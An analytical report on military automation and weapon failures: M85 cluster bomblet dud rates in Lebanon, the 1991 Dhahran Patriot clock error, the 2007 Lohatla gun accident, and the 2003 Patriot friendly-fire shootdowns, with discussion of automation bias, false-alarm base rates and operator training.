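Israel had not released its firing data, so the team worked from the traces that strikes had left on the ground. At another site they found 20 duds in a square 50 meters across. Each shell held 49 bomblets, so at a 1 percent dud rate about 40 shells would have had to hit that square, which would have left obvious signs.

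Three sites are too few to give an average for a whole war. The team could sample only places where someone had already reported duds, which biases the result upward. After a brief visit to a different site, another clearance group put the rate there at 1.5 to 3 percent, though it expected a full search to find more. King and colleagues also left out shells that had failed to open properly, including three that left 43 duds at a single site, which lowers the result. The true average could be well below 10 percent and still be several times the figure from the trials.

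### Why the trials were misleading

The M85 arms itself in the air. The spin of the shell frees a locking pin, and a slide then moves the detonator under the striker. The self-destruct device can fire only if the slide has moved, so anything that stops the slide disables both the main fuze and this backup. In the Norwegian trial, only about one dud in ten had armed. Without the self-destruct device, the dud rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11 percent. The trial also took place on hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always fires, so the self-destruct device was largely untested.

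Spin could also damage the bomblets. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster and puts more stress on the parts inside. The dud rate rose to 1.47 percent with the largest charge the Norwegian guns could take, and Israeli and British guns can use a larger one. Many of the duds in Lebanon had crimped fuzes, broken parts or torn ribbons (each bomblet trails a ribbon as it falls).

Battlefield conditions also cause bomblets to fail. Soft ground and plants cushion the impact, and branches catch the ribbons. Norwegian testers once planted spruce trees on their range and found no bomblets in them, but olive trees in southern Lebanon caught many. If a crew sets the shell's timer wrongly or misjudges the height of a slope, the shell may release the bomblets too low to arm. Explosives and metal parts also age. Trials are usually too small to confirm a failure rate as low as 1 percent,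 even under ideal conditions.

These differences help explain why trials tend to underestimate dud rates, but they do not fully explain the gap in Lebanon. The ground there was mostly hard, the vegetation was light, and the gun crews were professionals who faced no return fire. King and colleagues expected worse results in most other wars. They could not say how many duds each cause produced.

Some of the gap came from how failure was defined. The M85's promoters sometimes cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which counts only duds that have armed, on the assumption that unarmed duds are not hazardous. Norwegian researchers tested that assumption by tumbling 133 unarmed duds of two types in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling. They expected none to explode, but 32 did.

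The number of duds depends on how many weapons are fired as well as on the failure rate. The local mine action center estimated that Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, so even a dud rate of 1 percent would have left 40,000. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) compares two versions of a missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 submunitions. If both had a dud rate of 10 percent, 500 missiles would leave 50 duds with single warheads and 47,500 with submunitions. Swarms of small drones would raise the same problem.

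### The ban and its limits in 2026

Before the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that had self-destruct devices or dud rates under 1 percent. The final treaty bans cluster munitions whatever their dud rate, except for certain submunitions that can each detect and engage a single target and have electronic safeguards against becoming duds. The negotiators thus treated a more discriminating sensor as a way to protect civilians. This is also the best argument for greater autonomy in weapons, and it depends on how well the sensor discriminates.

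The United States did not join the treaty and adopted its own 1 percent limit in 2008, to take effect after 2018. The Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017, and commanders may still use older types in extreme situations, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The convention had 112 member states in September 2026. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that members had destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, which held 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are not members, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that the State Department notified Congress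 in August 2026 of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine.

Of the 1,063 people whom monitors recorded as killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, 946 were victims of attacks and 117 of remnants. Fuzes that never failed would have prevented about one in nine of these casualties. Most of the harm came from bomblets that exploded as designed, over areas too wide to contain only soldiers. Duds keep killing for decades, so a single year's count understates their share.

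### Comparison with loitering munitions

Like these older weapons, a loitering munition that flies without a radio link cannot be recalled, and its description of a target may be crude. The seeker of Israel's Harpy responds to radar signals much as a mine responds to weight, and it cannot identify people standing beside the antenna. A drone trained to recognize vehicles from pictures has a more detailed description, but it can still confuse objects that look alike to its camera. Crews can steer some torpedoes through a thin wire, which partly makes up for the lack of recall. If the wire breaks, the torpedo has to continue alone or shut down, and drone designers face the same choice about a jammed radio link.

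A drone is harder to contain than a mine because it can fly for several hours. An army can map and fence a minefield, but it cannot fence off every place a drone might reach. The Tang's torpedo endangered the men who had fired it, and they watched it turn and had a few seconds to react. A drone that goes wrong 100 kilometers away endangers people its crew cannot see. However, a drone's battery or fuel runs out within hours, so it cannot stay active for decades as a mine can, although its warhead may remain as a dud.

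All of the M85 bomblets that investigators saw in Lebanon dated from 1990, and nobody could have corrected their fuzes without taking the shells apart. A drone is easier to repair because its manufacturer can correct the target-recognition software across a whole fleet in a day. But a faulty update can spread just as fast, and any update that changes how the software classifies objects makes earlier test results less reliable. Even the M85's trials gave far too low a failure rate, though its design did not change between trial and war.

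## The Dhahran clock error of 1991 and the Lohatla gun accident of 2007

On February 25, 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot air defense battery protected the nearby air base, but it never fired because its computer failed to track the Scud. A timing error of about a third of a second had built up in the computer.

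In October 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers of its own battery at the Lohatla training ground. Investigators traced the accident to a broken mechanical part, although early reports had blamed a computer for this accident too.

### A tenth of a second in 24 bits

The fullest official account of the Dhahran error is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. When the Patriot's radar detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next detection. It then processes only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. Detecting an object inside the gate confirms that a Scud is coming. If the computer puts the gate in the wrong place, it filters out the real missile's echo.

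The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so an hour was 36,000 ticks, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third. The digits run 0.000110011001100… without end. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, with room for 23 digits after the point. The computer dropped the remaining digits and used about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1. The error per tick was therefore

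0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.

In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud covers several hundred meters in that time. The table gives GAO's figures for the clock error and the shift. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 percent of the gate after eight hours, and the last column assumes that the shift grew steadily from there.

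| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours, so it had probably been unable to track Scuds for over three days. GAO's figures are slightly inconsistent. A shift of 687 meters implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second, but the report also gives a speed of 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 meters. Either distance puts the missile well outside the gate.

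### Why the errors did not cancel

*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) points out that this arithmetic does not fully explain the failure. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If both pulse times are slow by a third of a second, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error.

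Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, traced the failure to a wartime software change. Programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore sometimes subtracted a time converted by the old, inaccurate method from one converted by the new, accurate method.

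Suppose two pulses arrive one second apart after 100 hours. If the computer uses the old conversion for both times, it gets 360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567, or one second to within a millionth of a second. If it uses the new conversion for the later pulse only, it gets 360,001 − 359,999.6567, or 1.3433 seconds. It then places the Scud hundreds of meters ahead of its true position.

Skeel does not name his sources, and GAO does not mention the incomplete repair. But his account, unlike GAO's, explains why the shift grew the longer the system ran. If Skeel is right, the rounding error barely affected tracking until someone partly corrected it.

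### Two weeks of warning

The Patriot's designers had planned for Soviet aircraft over Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in one place for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

Israeli commanders attached portable data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. On February 11, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data, which showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but officials did not use the data to calculate that limit. They assumed that, unlike the Israelis, other crews did not run their systems for eight hours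 at a stretch.

The office nevertheless corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a correction was coming, but it did not specify how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

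The crew could have avoided the failure without the new software by switching the computer off and on, which reset its clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing this every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. The clock error explains why the battery did not engage, but the 28 soldiers might have died even if it had fired, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

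### What happened at Lohatla

The Lohatla gun was a twin-barreled 35 mm Oerlikon Mark V, which crews could aim by hand or through a computer. The day after the accident on October 12, 2007, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun had swung through a full circle and fired hundreds of shells. According to the article, an officer tried to shut the gun down but could not, because a "computer gremlin" had taken over.

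Four days after the Lohatla accident, the defense minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described it to parliament. According to his statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), eight guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart, firing at ground targets up to two kilometers away. The crews had set the guns to manual, so they aimed at the target and then clamped the barrels in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left until it pointed along the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells. The burst hit the next gun and killed or injured members of the crews beyond it. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

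Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. Lekota's written statement puts it at under a second, while the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as telling parliament it lasted one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so 15 to 20 shells would take about two seconds and eight shells just under one. In every version, the accident was over before an officer could have reached the gun, so the description of it as a weapon that nobody could stop is almost certainly wrong.

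### Software fault or broken part

Much of the case for a software fault came from Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defense artillery in the 1990s. He told the technology site ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times in trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated it anyway, and did so without Oerlikon's help because the country was under an arms embargo.

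This experience was relevant but about a decade old, and Young had not examined the gun at Lohatla. His argument weakened further when Lekota disclosed that the guns had been on manual. A week after Lekota's statement, the American news program Democracy Now! still used the label "robotic" in *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007).

Some early mechanical explanations were also guesses. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes Jim O'Halloran, an air defense specialist at the publisher Jane's, who suggested that a jammed shell had gone off and set the turret spinning. He was right to doubt the software theory, but investigators found a different mechanical fault.

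In January 2008, a military board of inquiry announced that a connection had broken between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side, according to Semono's *Lekota* (2008). The lever's name, "hand-motor actuator selector," suggests that it switched the gearbox between a hand crank and a motor. Inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a 35 mm gun in another country, and Lekota, the defence minister, said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it. A soldiers' union quoted in Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) said a police ballistics report also pointed to a mechanical malfunction.

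The mechanical explanation is much better supported than the software one. It is based on a broken part and similar damage in other guns, while the software theory is based on recollections of earlier trials. But the public findings don't fully explain what turned the gun. If the broken connection left the motor engaged, something still had to make the motor turn. The recoil of a single barrel might instead have pushed a loose mount around, but the clamp should have prevented that.

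A sheared pin alone was probably not enough to cause the accident. If the damage to the ten guns dated from before October 12 and those guns were spread randomly through the army, a battery of eight had about an 87 percent chance of including at least one. Batteries had presumably been firing such guns for some time without killing anyone. Two days before the accident, another battery did the same exercise and fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of its eight guns.

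The missing condition may have been a set of end stops, which block a gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit. Young told Engelbrecht that the information he had suggested they were not in place. A computer kept the gun within set limits in electric mode but apparently not in manual mode, so only the clamp and any end stops kept the barrels pointing away from the other crews.

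The board and the police found no negligence, but outsiders cannot check that conclusion. In January 2008, Lekota's spokesman said the whole report was unlikely to be published, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). A later defense minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, an opposition politician urged her to release it and asked why the pins that limit the firing area had not stopped the gun. A fault in a hidden part could excuse the crew for the gun's swing, but it would not excuse whoever was responsible for fitting the pins if they were missing.

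### Ding's theory of military software accidents

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) uses Dhahran to introduce his software development lifecycle theory. Armed forces usually buy software through what engineers call the waterfall model, in which officials first write requirements, a contractor then designs and codes the program, and soldiers try it near the end. Ding argues that this model makes accidents more likely in three ways. Soldiers get confusing controls. Developers miss hidden faults because they do not learn how soldiers will really use the system. When soldiers do find a fault, it is often too late or too expensive to redesign the software.

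Ding illustrates confusing controls by quoting John Hawley, an Army psychologist, on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding proposes building software in short cycles and letting soldiers test each version.

Ding presents this as an alternative to normal accident theory, which attributes accidents to complexity and tight coupling, and to high reliability theory, which emphasizes training and culture. He objects that scholars who apply either theory to military software look mainly at what happens after a weapon enters service. By then, officials and contractors have made most of the decisions that affect safety.

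The Dhahran failure is evidence against the idea that complexity alone causes such accidents. The Army knew about the error two weeks beforehand and had already written a correction. The error grew over four days, and a reboot took less than two minutes, so people had ample time to intervene. If Skeel is right, complexity still played a part, because the programmers had to find every place in an old program that needed the new conversion and missed some.

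The original procurement is harder to blame. Soldiers consulted in the 1970s would probably have described the same war in Europe the designers had in mind, with batteries that moved every few hours. Ding concedes that users cannot foresee every situation, but his theory applies here only if they would have foreseen this one, or at least had a better chance of doing so than the designers. The more damaging gap in communication came in February 1991, when the system had been in service for years. It was also largely within the Army, between the project office and the crews, whereas Ding emphasizes the distance between the Army and its contractors.

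GAO's evidence suggests, contrary to Ding's claim, that a better organizational culture could have prevented the failure. An office more worried about failure would have turned the Israeli measurement into a time limit and told crews to reboot before they reached it. American commanders could have recorded their own data. High reliability theory recommends these habits.

Short development cycles do not fully solve the problem either. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, partly in response to reports from users. According to Skeel, one of these modifications caused the harmful mismatch, and the version released on February 16 corrected it. The Army had not tested the modified software by running it for several days, and it carried out an endurance test only after the war.

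Ding also cites four other cases. Three are accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The fourth is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where he credits software developed in short cycles with reducing the risks. These cases can show how poor feedback contributes to an accident, but not how much it raises the risk. If most military software is developed with the waterfall model, so is most of the software that never caused an accident. A fair comparison would need accident rates for both methods.

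Ding limits his theory to software and suggests that a fixed sequence may suit hardware, whose failures are easier to predict. The Lohatla accident is a reason to doubt this. The pin was a simple part, but predicting its failure depended on reports from other users, and by Lekota's account those reports never reached South Africa. In both accidents, users in another country had encountered the fault first. The Israeli warning about the clock error did reach the US Army, which passed it on to its crews without a number they could act on.

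## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the opposite error twice, shooting down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2 and killing three airmen. Their computers had classified both jets as missiles. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto it.

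A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch tracked objects on screens. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies each object, but an operator has to authorize the launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires by itself unless an operator stops it, which makes it a human-supervised weapon. The battery that killed the Tornado crew was in semi-automatic mode, and the one that killed the F/A-18 pilot was, by most accounts, in automatic mode.

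### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time, killing both men on board. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

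The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They then fired in self-defense, which their rules of engagement allowed against anti-radiation missiles.

The computer recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet descending toward its base met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The computer applied its criteria as written, so this was a misidentification without a malfunction.

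The malfunction was on the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted IFF code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the transponder's power supply had probably failed without warning the crew. The Royal Air Force had procedures for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the crew could not follow them without knowing about the failure.

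The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They may have made little difference that night, because a power failure on the Tornado could have stopped it from replying in either mode.

The IFF query was also a weaker check than it seemed, because the Tornado's failure to reply had already helped the computer class it as a missile. The crew then seem to have taken the same failure to reply as confirmation.

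The inquiry board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, accepts that figure but gives three minutes between the classification and the jet's destruction, a period that also includes a repeated IFF query and the missile's flight. The board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, so even a short delay might have saved the Tornado. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

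Press reports described the crew as inexperienced. The Register (2004) quoted a phrase about "inexperienced US troops," and Flight International (2004) called the operators newly trained. In the inquiry summary, the board calls the crew fully trained. Neither press description appears there or in the statement to Parliament by Caplin (2004), a junior defense minister. The board criticized the content of the crew's training, which had focused on generic threats rather than on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

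The American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense," according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Caplin also blamed the broad criteria and rules of engagement that could not protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. His explanation is more useful because transponders fail often enough that an air defense system must be safe without them.

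### What "autonomous" meant for this battery

The inquiry board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. In air defense, this means that a battery is fighting without direct links to its headquarters, not that its computer chose to fire. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery.

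The crew therefore had a poor view of the surrounding airspace. The board thought that a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. They might have seen that the supposed missile was one of two jets on a published return route. The Cove reports that the other jet's IFF was working. Planners had also written the return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

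*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, confirms that the battery needed human approval for each engagement and that the operator accepted the computer's wrong label. The battery was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. According to The Cove, it was also under a "weapons tight" order, which permits fire only at targets identified as hostile. The order did not protect the Tornado, because the identification came from the computer.

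The crew showed automation bias, but they had few ways to check the computer's classification of the aircraft. Their only independent source of information, the link to headquarters, was mostly missing, and they were trained and required to act on the classification.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The day before, a Patriot crew had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-radiation missile.

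The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar was American. But a system that misidentifies friendly aircraft can provoke their pilots to attack it. An article by Trench Art, a website on military affairs, quotes another F-16 pilot who said that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and who was glad to have one fewer radar to worry about. It also cites the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that many allied pilots feared the Patriot more than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. Some had dropped decoys, maneuvered hard and radioed controllers to make a battery break its lock.

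### False tracks and the loss of an F/A-18

Patriot crews had warning before the war that the system might target friendly aircraft. It had done so in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, reported that the radars kept showing ballistic missiles that did not exist and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

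A battery in Jordan had also reported false tracks before the invasion. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs acknowledged that nobody had told certain Patriot units in Kuwait about this. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so the battalion's crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

After the Tornado loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a computer in automatic mode could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley explains that they wanted a second look before each engagement.

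Just after midnight on April 2, two F/A-18s were flying south from a bombing mission over Baghdad. They passed near Karbala, where American forces expected attacks with chemical warheads. An E-3C radar aircraft tracked both jets and reported them as friendly, but the Patriot system listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the E-3C's, according to CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US military. One battery then reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command center accepted the report. A second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and calculated that the missile was heading toward the battery.

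Investigators concluded that these reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command took 20 months to release the findings. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, which left them open to a common-cause failure, so the reports were not independent confirmation. Agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than agreement with the E-3C would have been.

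Sources disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. The Post reports that the command center ordered two missiles launched. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as their launchers were ready. CNA and Riggs also describe an order to change the launchers' status, followed within seconds by an automatic launch, although Riggs had left the battalion by then and relied on unnamed sources. If these three accounts are right, readying the launchers under the standby rule was enough to fire them.

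Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the leading jet, was killed. It is unclear whether the Patriot's computer misclassified his aircraft or detected something that was not there. CNA writes that the system classed the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference created a false track where nothing was flying, and that the interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no missile and locked onto the jet nearby. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), similarly thought that closely spaced batteries had picked up each other's radar signals. He noted that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets.

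Better classification would help prevent similar shootdowns if the radar had tracked the jet and mislabeled it. If the target never existed, an IFF query aimed at its position might have gone unanswered even though White's transponder worked. Investigators had little chance of determining which had happened because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

The other F/A-18 survived. A battery about 100 miles to the south received an order to fire on it after the jet's symbol also changed from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. The officers there had more time because they were further away, and they waited to examine the flight data. The crew near Karbala could have called up the same data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. The next day, that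 crew saw 15 supposed missiles at once while out of contact with the command center. They had authority to fire but no longer trusted the computer, and they held their fire.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success." Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Data from other sensors supported the conclusion that eight of the intercepts succeeded, and the board judged the ninth a probable success.

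Its task force was harsher about the friendly fire. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. Batteries also lacked a shared picture of the sky. The task force found that people tended to assume Patriots, radar aircraft and warships routinely exchanged tracks, but the necessary links often did not exist. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack and was a poor match for this war.

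In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. The task force estimated that Patriots might have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown. Its 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy compares the 41,000 friendly sorties with nine missile engagements, not enemy aircraft. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

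### Why an accurate system can give mostly false alarms

The ratio has a large effect on how far an operator should trust an alarm. Suppose that a radar tracks 4,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile missile. Suppose also that its computer raises an alarm for 95 percent of hostile missiles and only 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft. These error rates are invented, since the Army has not published the real ones. For each hostile missile, the operator can expect

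1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real alarms and 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 false ones.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 4) ≈ 19%.

The computer correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft, yet about four of every five alarms are false. In the table, the computer stays the same and only the air traffic changes.

| Friendly tracks per hostile missile | False alarms per hostile missile | Share of alarms that are real |
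|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 49% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 19% |

An operator who fires at every alarm would nearly always be right during a massed missile attack but usually wrong over Iraq. For 95 percent of alarms to be real with 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, the computer could misclassify only one friendly aircraft in 80,000. If most alarms in training are real missiles, crews learn to trust alarms to a degree justified only under the conditions in the first row of the table.

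Patriots actually fired in eleven engagements, and nine of the targets were real missiles, which looks better than 19 percent. But this record counts only launches, not all alarms. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, most of which crews evidently dismissed.

A single ratio for all threats also hides a difference between the two losses. Iraq fired ballistic missiles, so an alarm for one could be real. But anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq's aircraft stayed on the ground, so almost any alarm for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile would have been false, however accurate the computer was. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have been certain of this on the fourth day of the war, but planners could have judged that the threat was small.

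### Hawley on trust, training and vigilance

John Hawley, who later led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance, traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work in lower and busier airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

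That changed in 1991 because Scuds arrived too fast for the semi-automatic mode. After the Gulf War, the Army was convinced that the Patriot had performed superbly. Hawley argues that this led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that Patriots also fired at false targets in that war. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to shorten training and staff its crews with less experienced soldiers.

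Hawley argues more broadly that people are poor at supervising automation. Major General Michael Vane, an air defense commander, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Few people can stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. Operators who only watch also lose track of the situation, so when an alarm comes, they have to work out what is happening before they can judge the computer's answer. Over time, they lose the skills they would need to take over.

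Automation therefore increases the need for training, although organizations often expect it to reduce that need. Hawley faults the Army for relying on rote drills, which prepared crews to follow a procedure but not to question an unusual track. An internal Army briefing supports his criticism. It found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with a soldier at the controls.

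The evidence fits Hawley's points about trust and training better than his point about boredom. Both crews reacted promptly to false alarms, and the crew near Karbala was expecting an attack. Boredom may still have contributed to the F/A-18 loss, since CNA found the operator had not been following the available information before the alarm, including reports that the jets were friendly. Hawley is judging an institution that ignored his advice, but he gave that advice 11 years before the shootdowns, so his explanation is not just hindsight.

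His account also casts doubt on the Defense Science Board's main remedy, which was to give operators more involvement and control. The standby rule did that, and a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18 afterwards. The southern battery shows that a crew can catch a false alarm when it has time, relevant data and a reason to doubt the computer, but adding a person without these conditions achieves little.

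After 2003, the Army improved matters by accepting that the system could be wrong, adding oversight to engagement decisions and teaching trainees how to check the computer's classification. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

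### The cost of holding fire

Narrower criteria and more cautious crews would have reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but they could also have let real missiles through. Suppose narrower criteria cut the invented false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent and the detection rate from 95 to 80 percent. With nine hostile missiles and 36,000 friendly tracks, false alarms would fall from 36 to about 4, while the expected number of missed missiles would rise from 0.45 to 1.8. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many false alarms the crews would have caught anyway and on what the missiles were carrying.

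Firing can be the better choice even when an alarm is probably false. Assume that an unopposed missile would kill ten soldiers, a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, and interceptors always hit. If the chance that the alarm is real is 19 percent, holding fire leads to 0.19 × 10 = 1.9 expected deaths and firing leads to 0.81 × 2 = 1.6. Commanders in Iraq feared chemical warheads, which could have killed far more than ten. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits the nine intercepts with saving many lives, and Riggs reports that the first intercept protected a camp of 4,000 soldiers.

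This argument is much stronger for ballistic missiles than for the Tornado. Iraq posed little threat from anti-radiation missiles, so narrower criteria for that class would have reduced protection only slightly. The calculation also leaves out the option of using part of the available minute for another check.

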